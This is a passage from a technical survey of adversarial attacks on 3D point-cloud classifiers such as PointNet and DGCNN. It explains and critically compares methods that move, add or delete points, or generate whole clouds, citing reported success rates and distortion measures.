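For data read by software, the sensor's own measurement error would be a more natural standard, since software would have no basis for flagging a change that ordinary noise could have produced. Kim and colleagues come close to this idea when they describe their altered scans of real objects as indistinguishable from common noise, though they base this on pictures, not a statistical test. Comparing a change with sensor error would require distances in metres, but scaling every object to the same ball discards its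 size. A shift of 0.0158 in the scaled data corresponds to about 4 centimetres on a car and about a millimetre on a mug.

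## Attacks that move existing points

A perturbation attack moves each point in a cloud by a small offset. For a cloud of 1,024 points with three coordinates each, the attacker has 3,072 numbers to choose. Small random offsets rarely change the label, so the attacks below choose offsets using the network's gradients, which requires white-box access.

### Minimising a loss and a distance together

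Xiang and colleagues treated the search as a single minimisation. With X for the original cloud, δ for the full set of offsets and t for the target class, the attack looks for the δ that minimises

margin(X + δ) + λ × ‖δ‖

margin(X′) = max( 0, highest logit of any class other than t − logit of t )

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the offsets, and the margin loss measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. If the classifier gives a car logits of 6.0 for car, 3.5 for sofa and 1.0 for plant, the margin loss for the target "plant" is 5.0. The loss falls to 0 when the plant logit equals the highest of the others, and stays at 0 if it rises further. After that, only the distance term has any effect, and it pulls the points back towards their starting positions. The finished cloud therefore tends to lie just across the boundary between two classes.

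The weight λ balances the two terms. If λ is too small, the attack succeeds but the damage is obvious. If it is too large, the points hardly move and the label stays the same. Xiang and colleagues ran a ten-step binary search for λ in every attack. Such a search raises λ after a success, which favours smaller offsets, and lowers it after a failure. The program keeps the successful cloud with the smallest distance.

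In 2018, this attack fooled PointNet on all 2,250 pairs of victim object and target class. The L2 norm of the perturbation averaged 0.3032, ranging from 0.0874 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.4674 for the hardest.

Spread evenly over 1,024 points, a norm of 0.3032 comes to 0.3032/√1,024, or about 0.0095 per point, which is about 2 centimetres on a car 4.5 metres long. The even spread is only illustrative, since about 80% of the points moved less than 0.005 and most of the others moved no more than 0.03. The conversion also assumes that 0.3032 is the norm itself and not its square. The paper's formula defines it that way, and the data on individual points are consistent with it, because the remaining fifth of the points would then have moved by roughly 0.02 each. If 0.3032 were the squared norm, they would have moved by nearly 0.04, more than the 0.03 that most of them stayed within.

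Searching for λ is slow because each step repeats the whole optimisation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues add that balancing the terms can make an attack fail or swing back and forth across the class boundary. Their attack, Eidos, alternates between the two goals. While the label is still correct, it follows the gradient of the classification loss. Once the label is wrong, it reduces the distance, moving only in directions that leave the classification loss roughly unchanged.

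### One-step and repeated gradient attacks

A cheaper family of attacks fixes a budget in advance and tries to do as much damage as possible within it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for images in 2014. It computes the gradient g of the classification loss once and takes a single step:

X′ = X + ε × sign(g)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each coordinate's gradient, up or down. Every point with a full gradient therefore moves the same distance along one of eight diagonals. Liu and colleagues found this too restrictive for 3D shapes and mainly tested a version that divides the gradient by its overall length:

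X′ = X + ε × g/‖g‖

This limits the L2 norm of the whole change to ε and lets each point move in any direction.

A gradient describes the loss only near the current cloud, so one long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Repeated attacks take several steps and recompute the gradient after each. On PointNet with all 40 classes, the one-step L2 attack succeeded on 58.8% of objects and the ten-step version on 90.1%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a repeated attack that also moves any point that has left the permitted region back to its edge after every step.

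These rates are not directly comparable with the 100% of Xiang and colleagues. A gradient attack with a fixed budget fails when the budget runs out, while the optimisation can move points as far as necessary and then searches for a smaller change. The optimisation's extra computation seems to produce smaller changes. Liu and colleagues' ten-step attack had an average L2 norm of 0.6 on their 16 distinct classes, about twice the 0.3032 of Xiang and colleagues' targeted attacks, even though targeted attacks are harder. For their own targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 1 to 5 and succeeded 79.6% of the time.

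### Why a few points become spikes

The L2 norm squares each movement and so penalizes long ones heavily, but attacks that minimize it can still produce spikes because points differ greatly in how much they affect the logits. For small offsets, the classification loss falls by roughly the sum of each point's offset multiplied by its gradient. Moving every point in proportion to its gradient achieves a given fall with the smallest L2 norm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 points have gradients of length 10 and the other 990 have gradients of length 0.5. Each of the 10 then moves 20 times as far as each of the others, and together the 10 account for 80% of the total squared movement.

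Maximum pooling makes this imbalance worse. Liu and colleagues note that a PointNet point that supplies no maximum has a gradient of zero, so the attack does not move it. The attack can raise a pooled value by moving a single point, which can leave the surface to reach a higher value, but to lower the pooled value it has to change every point whose value is close to the maximum. Moving a few points off the surface is therefore often the easiest way to push the pooled feature towards another class.

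The objective also does not tie a point to its neighbours. Lou and colleagues argue that, for this reason, a penalty on distance or shape will always fail to constrain a few points when the classification goal is hard to reach.

The attack depends heavily on these few points. In the outlier-filter test by Wen and colleagues, removing about ten points per cloud cut the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack to 1.42%. The margin loss could also explain part of the drop, because a cloud just across the class boundary is easy to push back. To check, Wen and colleagues gave the same attack a loss that keeps falling as the target class's lead grows. This version succeeded only 3.21% of the time after filtering, so the stray points seem to be the main weakness.

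### GeoA3

Wen and colleagues designed GeoA3 to spread the changes more evenly. It minimises

−log(probability of t) + β × ( Chamfer + 0.1 × Hausdorff + curvature consistency )

The probability is the network's softmax output for the target class, and β weights the three distance terms. The attack runs as follows:

1. For each original point, the program fits a plane to the 16 nearest neighbours and stores the direction perpendicular to it.
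2. It passes the altered cloud through the network and computes the classification loss.
3. It finds the original point nearest to each altered point and uses these pairs to compute the three distance terms.
4. It moves all the points a short way in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made 500 updates.
5. It changes β by binary search and starts again, for ten runs in all.

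The attack therefore takes 5,000 updates to produce one adversarial cloud. Unlike the margin loss, the classification loss never reaches zero, so the attack can keep lowering it even after the cloud is misclassified as the target. With only two classes, the loss is 0.64 when the target's logit leads by 0.1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3.

Each distance term acts on the cloud differently. The Chamfer term pulls every point gently back towards the original surface. The Hausdorff term depends only on the point farthest from that surface, so each update pulls back that one point, and hundreds of updates shorten the spikes one after another. The curvature term penalises any point that rises or sinks without its neighbours.

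Wen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and measured how many targeted attacks on PointNet still succeeded with the filter in place. Without the filter, every version succeeded every time.

| Attack | 1% of points dropped | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 83.47% | 52.61% | 31.58% | 11.71% |
| GeoA3 without Chamfer | 82.17% | 50.08% | 30.24% | 10.01% |
| GeoA3 without Hausdorff | 24.51% | 11.68% | 6.60% | 3.12% |
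| GeoA3 without curvature | 53.85% | 14.88% | 5.57% | 2.00% |
| GeoA3 with margin loss | 78.62% | 44.98% | 21.16% | 4.44% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 23.84% | 14.50% | 11.12% | 8.12% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.42% | 0.98% | 0.80% | 0.49% |

The Chamfer term hardly matters. The Hausdorff term matters most when the filter drops few points, because the first points dropped are the worst outliers. Once the filter drops 10%, the curvature term matters slightly more than the Hausdorff term, since an attack that spreads its changes over many points is weakened less by losing some of them. The stronger loss also helps most under heavy filtering, but it produces a less smooth surface than the margin loss. The number of points made little difference, and 80.80% of attacks survived the 1% filter on clouds of 4,096 points.

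A later paper, *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025), found a less consistent advantage for GeoA3 when it tested untargeted versions of both attacks on six networks and applied an outlier filter. On PointNet, 47.98% of GeoA3's attacks still succeeded after filtering, against 13.33% for the method of Xiang and colleagues. On DGCNN the rates were close, at 45.26% and 43.08%. On PointMLP, a newer network that uses simple layers instead of attention, GeoA3 did worse, with 13.19% against 25.89%. The filter settings and the attackers' goals differed from those of Wen and colleagues, so neither result refutes the other. But the 83% to 1% contrast applies to targeted attacks on PointNet, where maximum pooling encourages spikes, and may not hold for other networks.

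### Sliding points along the surface

GeoA3 penalizes moving points off the surface, but a strong enough classification gradient can outweigh the penalty. SI-Adv, a 2022 attack by Huang and colleagues, instead restricts the direction of movement. According to Lou and colleagues, it switches to coordinates aligned with the tangent plane at each point, the plane that just touches the surface there, and moves the point only within that plane.

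The same restriction can be written in ordinary coordinates. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to the surface, the attack replaces a proposed offset δ with

δ − (δ · n) n

If the surface is horizontal and the gradient gives an offset of (0.03, 0.04, 0.12), the restriction removes the vertical part and leaves (0.03, 0.04, 0). The point moves 0.05 sideways instead of 0.13 mostly upward. On a flat tabletop, this changes only the spacing of the points, not the shape.

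Changing only the spacing of points can fool a classifier. Liu and colleagues tested an attack on CAD models in which every moved point had to return to the triangle it came from. The altered clouds were uneven samples of the original surface, yet 26.0% of attacks on PointNet succeeded. With a larger budget, the rate levelled off between 30% and 40%.

SI-Adv succeeds far more often, reaching 99.32% on PointNet in tests by Tang and colleagues, probably in part because its points can move more freely. A point can cross from one triangle to the next, and it leaves the surface wherever the surface bends. On a rounded part with a radius of 0.2, a sideways move of 0.05 lifts the point about 0.006 off the surface. At the edge of a table, the tangent plane extends past the tabletop, so a point can slide into empty air. This may be why Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that SI-Adv often produces outliers,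 although it is designed to preserve the shape.

### Hiding changes in complicated regions

HiT-Adv, the attack by Lou and colleagues, is designed to change an object's shape where a viewer would not notice. It gives each point two scores. One, from the saliency work of Zheng and colleagues, estimates how much the point contributes to the correct classification. The other measures how much the curvature varies around the point. The attack scales both scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them, so the highest totals go to points that contribute strongly to the classification and lie on complicated parts of the object.

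The program divides the cloud into regions, takes the highest-scoring point in each and keeps the best of these as centres. Each centre i gets an offset δᵢ and a width σᵢ. The other points then move by a weighted average of the centres' offsets, with weights that fall with distance d according to a Gaussian curve:

weight = exp( −d² / 2σ² )

If a point is 0.1 from centre A and 0.2 from centre B, and both widths are 0.1, the weights are 0.61 and 0.14, so A has 82% of the influence and B has 18%. If A's offset is 0.05 upwards and B's is 0.05 downwards, the point rises by about 0.032. A neighbour at almost the same distances rises by almost the same amount, so the surface bends and no single point sticks out.

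The attack adjusts the offsets and widths together. It penalises large offsets and favours wide curves, but allows narrower ones where the curvature already varies strongly. The changes are less local than the idea suggests because the formula divides by the sum of the weights. Each point's shares therefore add up to 1, so even a point far from every centre moves by a weighted average of their offsets. With a single centre, every point would move by the same offset.

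In tests by Tang and colleagues, HiT-Adv fooled PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN every time, and PointMLP on 91.02% of objects.

### Newer attacks and the ceiling on success rates

By 2025, nearly every white-box attack of this kind fooled nearly every undefended network. The table gives untargeted results on ModelNet40 for four newer examples: CageAttack from Tang and colleagues, WAAttack and SubAttack from *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, and a fourth attack from *Topo-ADV*.

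| Attack | Networks | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CageAttack (2025) | PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointMLP, PCT, Mamba3D | none fixed | 100% on all six |
| WAAttack (2025) | PointNet, DGCNN, PCT, CurveNet | 0.16 per coordinate, in a unit cube | 98.5% to 100% |
| SubAttack (2025) | PointNet, DGCNN, PCT, CurveNet | 0.16 per coordinate, in a unit cube | 99.8% to 100% |
| Topo-ADV (2026) | PointNet, DGCNN | 0.55 per point | 99.86% and 100% |

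Mamba3D is a state-space network related to PointMamba, and CurveNet collects features along curves that it traces through the cloud. The success rates cannot show which attack is best, because the 2018 method also reaches 100% on most of these networks in the newer papers' reruns. The budgets are loose or absent, so an attack can nearly always find a change that works. The newer methods differ in how they change the cloud and how much.

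### Deforming a surrounding cage

CageAttack borrows a technique from computer animation. An animator encloses a detailed character in a coarse mesh, called a cage, and moves the cage's corners to bend everything inside. The attack deforms a point cloud the same way, applying offsets to the cage's corners rather than to individual points.

The program begins with a sphere of triangles around the object. It splits triangles into four where the points beneath are dense or the surface bends sharply, choosing the top fifth. It then spends 2,000 iterations fitting the cage closely to the cloud while keeping the triangles smooth and similar in area. Finally, it writes every point p as a weighted average of the cage's corners c:

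p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

The weights are never negative, add up to 1, and stay fixed during the attack. The attack computes the gradient of the loss for each corner and moves only the corners. Nearby points have similar weights, so they move by similar amounts, which makes a lone spike very hard to produce. For example, if a corner moves by 0.1, a point with a weight of 0.50 for that corner moves by 0.050, and a neighbour with a weight of 0.48 moves by 0.048.

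The fit of the cage matters. When Tang and colleagues skipped both the splitting and the fitting, the success rate on PointNet fell from 100% to 96.59%, and the change in curvature was more than six times as large.

How CageAttack compares with older attacks depends on the measure. On PointNet, its curvature change was about a quarter of GeoA3's, but the two attacks had almost the same CSD scores, at 0.429 and 0.439. CSD measures how much a change disturbs the variation in curvature. *Topo-ADV* lists a CSD of 1.71 for GeoA3 on the same network and dataset, about four times as high for nominally the same attack. Tang and colleagues ran every method to its highest success rate with no common budget, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

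They also asked ten people to pick the most plausible of five altered clouds for each of 100 objects. CageAttack received 64.0% of the choices and HiT-Adv 20.7%. Mani-ADV, which stretches the object's surface, received only 9.3%, although it survived the outlier filter on PointNet more often than CageAttack did (87.00% against 67.58%). Plausibility is a looser standard than resemblance to the original, because a viewer who never sees the original has no reason to object to a car with a longer bonnet. But a large enough deformation could turn one kind of object into another, and the participants did not have to name what they saw.

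### Choosing which points to move

WAAttack and SubAttack also use the repeated gradient method, but move the points less. At each step, WAAttack weights each point by the length of its gradient divided by the largest gradient of any single coordinate in the cloud, so points with little influence barely move.

The attack also adjusts its step size to each object, so it treats objects near a class boundary differently from those far from one. It tries a step and measures how much the loss falls as a percentage of the starting loss. If the loss falls by more than 4%, the step size stays the same. If it falls by less, the attack multiplies the step size by 1.6. If it does not fall at all, the attack multiplies the step size by 0.8.

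SubAttack adds a choice of points. It divides the 1,024 points at random into four groups of 256, which can be combined in 15 ways. At each step it tries a small move on each combination and scores the result:

score = fall in classification loss − 0.1 × distortion

The distortion is a weighted sum of the Chamfer distance, the Hausdorff distance and the L2 norm. The attack then moves only the points in the best combination. Using more groups reduces the distortion further, but each added group roughly doubles the number of combinations. On DGCNN, going from four groups to eight cut the Chamfer distance by a fifth and made the attack almost seven times slower.

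*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* compared the methods on PointNet and ModelNet40. All six attacks below succeeded every time.

| Attack | Chamfer × 10,000 | Hausdorff × 100 | L2 norm | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 4.60 | 3.75 | 0.768 | 93.6 s |
| GeoA3 | 6.55 | 0.56 | 1.359 | 97.2 s |
| SI-Adv | 3.72 | 2.57 | 0.561 | 1.0 s |
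| HiT-Adv | 44.67 | 3.97 | 1.422 | 35.4 s |
| WAAttack | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.181 | 0.3 s |
| SubAttack | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.163 | 1.0 s |

The last two have low scores even though moving influential points furthest creates spikes. In an experiment on DGCNN, the weighting greatly reduced the Chamfer distance and the L2 norm but slightly increased the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the worst outlier. GeoA3 still has the lowest Hausdorff distance in the table, although its total movement is eight times SubAttack's. SubAttack's points move so little overall that even the furthest of them stay close to the surface.

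The table probably overstates the improvement over the 2018 attack. Xiang and colleagues reported an L2 norm of 0.3032 for targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks should need less movement, but the rerun gives 0.768. Scaling the objects to a cube instead of a ball cannot explain the whole difference. The rerun may have used less suitable settings or a version of PointNet that is harder to fool.

On real scans from ScanObjectNN, WAAttack succeeded on 98.0% to 99.8% of objects and SubAttack on 99.5% to 100%, depending on the network.

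### Altering holes and connected parts

*Topo-ADV* starts from a different idea, that a classifier might rely on a shape's topology. Topology covers the features that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A ring has one piece and one loop, and a hollow ball has one piece and one cavity. Strictly speaking, a point cloud has no loops or cavities, because it is only a set of separate points. Persistent homology is a method for finding the loops and cavities that the points suggest.

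The method places a small ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. Each ball starts as a separate piece, and pieces merge when their balls touch. A loop appears when a chain of balls closes into a ring, and it disappears when the balls grow enough to fill the middle. Cavities appear and disappear in the same way. The method records the radius at which each feature appears (its birth) and the radius at which it disappears (its death). The difference is the feature's lifetime. A long lifetime suggests a real feature of the object, while a short one usually reflects chance gaps between points. A plot of all the births and deaths is called a persistence diagram.

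For example, suppose twelve points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a ball grows around each point. Neighbouring balls touch when their radius reaches 0.26, and the twelve pieces merge into one loop. The balls fill the centre at a radius of 1, so the loop's lifetime is 0.74. If one point slides along the circle, halfway towards its neighbour, the gap behind it widens and the loop does not close until the balls' radius reaches 0.38. The loop's lifetime falls to 0.62, although every point is still on the circle.

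*Topo-ADV* computes these radii from a mesh of tetrahedra that joins the points. It adds each edge, triangle and tetrahedron to the shape when the growing radius reaches the radius of the ball through its corners. A birth or death therefore depends on at most four points. A program can calculate how it changes when one of them moves, so the attack has gradients for the topology as well as the logits.

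The attack minimises

10 × margin loss + 0.001 × topology term + 5 × geometry term

The margin loss is untargeted and requires some other class to lead the true one by at least 0.05. The geometry term penalises changes in distance, surface direction and curvature, as well as offsets that differ from those of neighbouring points. The topology term has two parts. One sums the lifetimes of the most persistent features, which the attack is designed to shorten at first and lengthen later. The other uses a small neural network to summarise the persistence diagram as a list of numbers and compares the altered cloud's summary with the original's. The stated aim is to make the summaries differ, but the printed formula adds their distance to a total that the attack minimises, which would bring them closer together.

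The attack runs PGD for up to 300 steps. After each step, it removes the part of every offset that points off the surface, as SI-Adv does, and shortens any offset longer than 0.55. In tests beyond ModelNet40, it fooled both PointNet and DGCNN on every object in ScanObjectNN and in ShapeNet Part, a set of synthetic objects in 16 classes.

These results do not show that changes in topology fool the network. On PointNet, the classification loss alone succeeded 99.19% of the time. Adding the topology term gave 99.09%, and the full method, with its geometry term and repeated starts, gave 99.86%. Because the classification loss alone succeeded almost every time, the experiment could show little benefit from the topology term. A much tighter budget would test it better.

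*Topo-ADV* also measures whether the shapes' topology changed, using the entropy of the lifetimes, which depends on how evenly they are distributed. Entropy shifted by about −1.49 for cavities but by only 0.06 for pieces and −0.03 for loops. The paper counts any difference in entropy as a change of topology, although almost any movement of the points would alter the entropy slightly. The paper gives no entropy figures for the attack without the topology term, so the shift in cavities could be a side effect of moving points to change the label.

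## Attacks that add or delete points

The attacks described so far keep the number of points fixed. A generation attack leaves every original point in place and adds new ones. If the original cloud X has n points and the attacker adds a set Z of k points, the classifier receives n + k points. PointNet can process the larger cloud because its max pooling works with any number of points.

An attacker who perturbs a cloud of 1,024 points can start every offset at zero, but one who adds points must first decide how many to add and where to put them. The attacker can't use gradients to choose how many to add, because a point that isn't in the cloud has no gradient. A point placed at random may also land inside PointNet's upper-bound shape, where it doesn't affect the max-pooled features. Its gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction in which to move it.

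### Starting on critical points

Xiang and colleagues solved this in 2018 with a method they call initialise-and-shift:

1. The program places the new points at exactly the same coordinates as critical points of the original.
2. It shifts the new points by minimising the margin loss plus a weighted distance, as in the perturbation attack, but with Hausdorff or Chamfer distance in place of the L2 norm. The original points stay fixed.
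3. It discards the new points that have barely moved.

At the start, the altered cloud has the same shape as the original, so the distance between them is zero. A copy of a critical point ties for the maximum in at least one channel, so even a tiny move can raise that channel's pooled value. A copy of a non-critical point might have to move some distance before it had any effect.

The attack fooled PointNet on all 2,250 pairs of object and target class, with either the Hausdorff or the Chamfer penalty. The averages given earlier, 88 added points for Hausdorff and 51 for Chamfer, count only points that are critical in the finished cloud and more than 0.01 from the original.

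With the Hausdorff penalty, the attack added only slightly more points for the hardest pair of classes than for the easiest (99 against 93), but the farthest point was much farther from the object. The squared Hausdorff distance rose from 0.0003 to 0.0210, which corresponds to a farthest point at 0.017 for the easiest pair and 0.145 for the hardest, or about 4 and 33 centimetres on a car 4.5 metres long. The largest distance of any added point was 0.18 with the Hausdorff penalty and 0.42 with the Chamfer penalty. On the same car, 0.42 is almost a metre.

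Kim and colleagues found a way to add fewer points. Their attack starts with copies of randomly chosen points and multiplies each copy's offset by a weight between 0 and 1. It penalises the sum of the weights rather than the number of added points, because the sum can shrink gradually. The attack drops copies whose weight reaches zero. With 38 added points on average, untargeted attacks on PointNet succeeded on 89.0% of ModelNet40 objects and 90.4% of real scans from ScanObjectNN.

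In the same comparison, the method of Xiang and colleagues added 200 points and succeeded on only 73.6% of ModelNet40 objects. These attacks were untargeted, which should have made them easier than the original targeted attacks, all of which succeeded. The rerun used at most 250 iterations, so it may not have included the original's long search for the weight λ.

Kim and colleagues also tested starting from critical points instead of random ones. On ScanObjectNN, this reduced the number of altered points from 37 to 29, but it lowered the success rate from 90.2% to 88.0% and made the Chamfer distance almost nine times as large. Random starting points also work on networks without critical points.

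### Raising and lowering the pooled feature

Maximum pooling restricts what an attacker can do by adding or deleting points. Suppose that PointNet has no alignment steps, so that each point's features depend only on its own coordinates. For every channel, with Z for the added points and D for the deleted ones:

maximum over X and Z together ≥ maximum over X

maximum over X without D ≤ maximum over X

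Adding points therefore never lowers a pooled value, and deleting points never raises one. Moving a point is the same as deleting it and adding one elsewhere, so it can raise the pooled value in some channels and lower it in others.

The four-point toy cloud introduced with PointNet has the pooled feature (0.9, 0.8, 0.7). Suppose that in the final classifier, a wrong class's score minus the right class's score is 2 × channel 2 − 3 × channel 1. The wrong class wins when this difference is positive.

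| Edit | Pooled feature | Lead of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | −1.1 |
| Add a point with features (0.2, 1.4, 0.3) | (0.9, 1.4, 0.7) | 0.1 |
| Delete p1 | (0.5, 0.8, 0.7) | 0.1 |
| Move p1 so that its features become (0.3, 1.0, 0.2) | (0.5, 1.0, 0.7) | 0.5 |

All three edits change the label. Adding a point can't reduce channel 1, which favours the correct class, but it can raise channel 2 enough to outweigh it. An attack that only raises pooled values can therefore still succeed every time.

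Deletion is more limited than addition. As long as p4 stays in the cloud, channel 1 cannot fall below 0.5, whatever else the attacker deletes. A densely sampled surface has many points that, like p4, keep a channel's value from falling far when others are deleted. An attacker who adds points can raise a channel to the highest value that the per-point network gives anywhere the distance penalty allows.

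This rule may not hold for the complete PointNet because of its learned alignment. Qi and colleagues describe the auxiliary network that predicts the 3-by-3 matrix as a small PointNet with its own maximum pooling over all the points. One added point can change the matrix, which changes the coordinates of every point before the main network computes any features. Some pooled values may then fall, even though the attacker deleted nothing. The second alignment step can have the same effect. Deleting a point that supplies no maximum in the final pooling isn't always harmless either, because that point may supply one in the alignment network.

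Xiang and colleagues attacked the complete network, so their added points could work through both routes. The rule also fails for PointNet++, DGCNN and other networks in which a point's features depend on its neighbours.

### Clusters and miniature airplanes

Dozens of separate points floating around an object have no clear physical equivalent, and Xiang and colleagues say that how to produce them in the real world is an open question. They therefore also tried a harder task, in which the attacker may add only one, two or three compact clusters:

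1. The program picks eight random objects of the target class and takes 32 critical points from each, choosing those that supply the maximum in the most channels.
2. It groups these 256 points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that collects points with enough close neighbours and sets isolated ones aside as outliers.
3. It keeps the largest one, two or three groups and thins or pads each to 32 points.
4. It places these points around the victim object and optimises their positions, with a penalty on the width of each cluster and a smaller one on its Chamfer distance from the object.

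This procedure starts from the critical points of the target class, while the attack with separate points starts from the victim's own. Xiang and colleagues treat dense groups of critical points as "vulnerable regions" and explain that the starting place matters because added points tend to get stuck near it. Maximum pooling may also help explain why the target's critical points are a good place to start. If the target is "chair", the critical points of chairs produce high values in the channels a chair activates, and adding similar points to a bottle raises the values in those channels. The bottle's own high values remain, but the attack succeeds if the chair's score exceeds the bottle's.

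Another version adds miniature airplanes instead of shapeless clusters. The program shrinks an airplane from the dataset to 30% of its size, samples 64 points from its surface and centres a copy on each vulnerable region. The optimisation then adjusts the points, with penalties for deforming the airplane and for its distance from the object under attack. Xiang and colleagues chose airplanes to represent small drones hovering around an object, and argue that people would be less suspicious of a recognisable shape.

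The table gives the 2018 results for targeted attacks on PointNet. The width is the average distance between the two points farthest apart in a cluster. The hardest pair is the combination of victim and target class with the lowest success rate.

| Number added | Clusters: success | Clusters: width | Clusters: hardest pair | Airplanes: success | Airplanes: hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
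| 1 | 78.8% | 0.54 | 4% | 54.6% | 8% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.31 | 64% | 93.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.18 | 80% | 97.3% | 56% |

Each pair of classes had 25 test objects, so the 4% in the first row is a single success. The averages don't show that one cluster almost never works for some class pairs.

The single clusters are also large. On the 4.5-metre car, a width of 0.54 would mean an object 1.2 metres across. With three clusters, each would measure about 40 centimetres across. If the clusters were balls, the three together would have only a ninth of the volume of the single one.

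Several small clusters probably work better than one because PointNet's channels respond to different regions of space. A single cluster has to spread out to affect enough channels, while three clusters can each raise the values of a different set.

The clusters often don't touch the object, either. The reported Chamfer distance for three clusters is 0.1744, in squared units. If this is an average per cluster, the points are typically about 0.42 from the object's surface, or roughly 95 centimetres on the car. If it is the sum over all three, they are about 0.24 away, or roughly 54 centimetres. Xiang and colleagues gave the Chamfer term a tenth of the weight they gave width, but they leave that choice to the attacker, who may prefer smaller or closer clusters.

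Adding airplanes succeeds less often because the attack can change their shape only slightly. When the attacker adds one airplane, the average L2 deformation is 0.55, or about 0.07 per point if spread evenly. The airplane is at most 0.6 long, so each point would move by roughly a tenth of its length, noticeably bending the shape. With three airplanes, the total deformation falls to 0.02, and the attack works almost entirely by positioning them.

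Even a small drone would not reproduce this experiment exactly, because a solid object between the sensor and the car would hide part of the car. The resulting cloud would gain points from the drone and lose points from the car behind it, whereas the simulated attack only adds points.

### Deleting points by saliency

Xiang and colleagues excluded deletion to keep the object's surface covered, but other researchers studied it because it requires no new coordinates. The attacker only chooses which points to leave out, for example by trying critical points one at a time, as Wicker and Kwiatkowska did. There are too many combinations to test them all, and because each point is either kept or deleted, there is no gradient to guide the search.

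Zheng and colleagues approximated deleting a point by gradually moving it to the cloud's centre, which they defined by the medians of the x, y and z coordinates. Points on the outside describe the object's shape, but a point at the centre should carry little information about the class, because every cloud has the same centre after alignment. To test this, they made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of 1,024 points in one and moving the same 100 to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs.

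The movement gives each point a saliency score, an estimate of how much its deletion would hurt the classification:

s = −(∂L/∂r) × r²

Here L is the classification loss, r is the point's distance from the centre, and ∂L/∂r is the rate at which the loss changes as the point moves outwards. The score is positive if moving the point inwards increases the loss. The factor r² gives more weight to outer points. For example, two points that both have a gradient of −0.5 but lie 0.8 and 0.3 from the centre have scores of 0.32 and 0.045.

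The attack deletes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores for the rest and repeats. It recomputes the scores because a point may become important only after its neighbour has been deleted. Deleting 200 points this way cut accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3% for PointNet, 58.5% for PointNet++ and 64.2% for DGCNN. With random deletion, all three stayed between about 87% and 91%. When the attack deleted 600 points, PointNet's accuracy fell almost to zero, compared with more than 80% for random deletion.

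Some points had negative scores, meaning that they pushed the network towards a wrong answer. Deleting them raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%, higher than its accuracy on the complete clouds. This is further evidence that the score measures a point's effect on the classification.

The saliency method tends to delete points in clumps, such as the entire base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues report that people also took several of the resulting clouds for other objects, and they show a bench that can mislead a human viewer after losing 5% of its points. They count this in the method's favor because it suggests that the score finds the parts people rely on, but it makes the method less convincing as an attack. If a lamp without its base looks like something else to everyone, the network has not clearly made a mistake. This supports the decision to exclude deletion, at least when the attacker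 may delete a large share of the cloud.

Commonly used versions delete 100 or 200 points, and Naderi and Bajić list these as Drop100 and Drop200. They also describe a variant that moves the chosen points towards the centre instead of deleting them. This keeps the point count at 1,024, so the variant is technically a perturbation attack, although it changes the shape in much the same way as deletion.

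Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested adding and deleting points under the same conditions in *APC*, a paper on defences. The table shows how many ModelNet40 objects each undefended network still classified correctly under untargeted, white-box attacks.

| Network | No attack | Separate points added | Clusters added | Points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 36.1% |
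| PointNet++ | 89.1% | 84.4% | 15.6% | 58.8% |
| DGCNN | 90.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 58.1% |

Deleting points did much less damage than adding them on both PointNet and DGCNN. For PointNet, this is consistent with the limit on how far deletion can lower pooled values. The gap also depends on how many points each attack may add or delete.

PointNet++'s 84.4% accuracy is unusually high, but the network probably isn't immune to added points, because clusters reduced its accuracy to 15.6%. An attack that moved points with the same kind of objective also left it at 80.9%. The two attacks that left accuracy high tend to stop just across the class boundary, and many implementations of PointNet++ begin sampling from a random point, so a second pass over the same cloud can give the original label again.

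Deletion has an advantage over addition because an outlier filter cannot restore missing points. When Jung and colleagues put such a filter in front of PointNet, its accuracy was 80.9% against separate added points and 84.3% against added clusters, but only 38.6% against deletion.

### Clouds made entirely by a generative model

"Generation" can also mean using a generative model to produce a whole adversarial cloud, with no original object to add points to. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach for images. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any input whose true label, as judged by people, differs from the network's answer. The definition sets no limit on distance because there is no original to measure from.

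Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to point clouds in *Generating Unrestricted 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*. Their system, AdvGCGAN, is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator takes random numbers and a requested label, such as "chair", and outputs a point cloud. The discriminator learns to distinguish these clouds from real ones, and an auxiliary classifier attached to it predicts their class.

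Training has two stages. In the first, the generator learns to produce clouds that the discriminator classifies as real and the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class. It is penalized for isolated or unevenly spaced points. In the second, an extra term rewards clouds that the target network mislabels. The generator can then produce adversarial clouds from random numbers alone. On chairs from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models, Dai and colleagues report success rates of 94.3% against PointNet and 98.6% against DGCNN.

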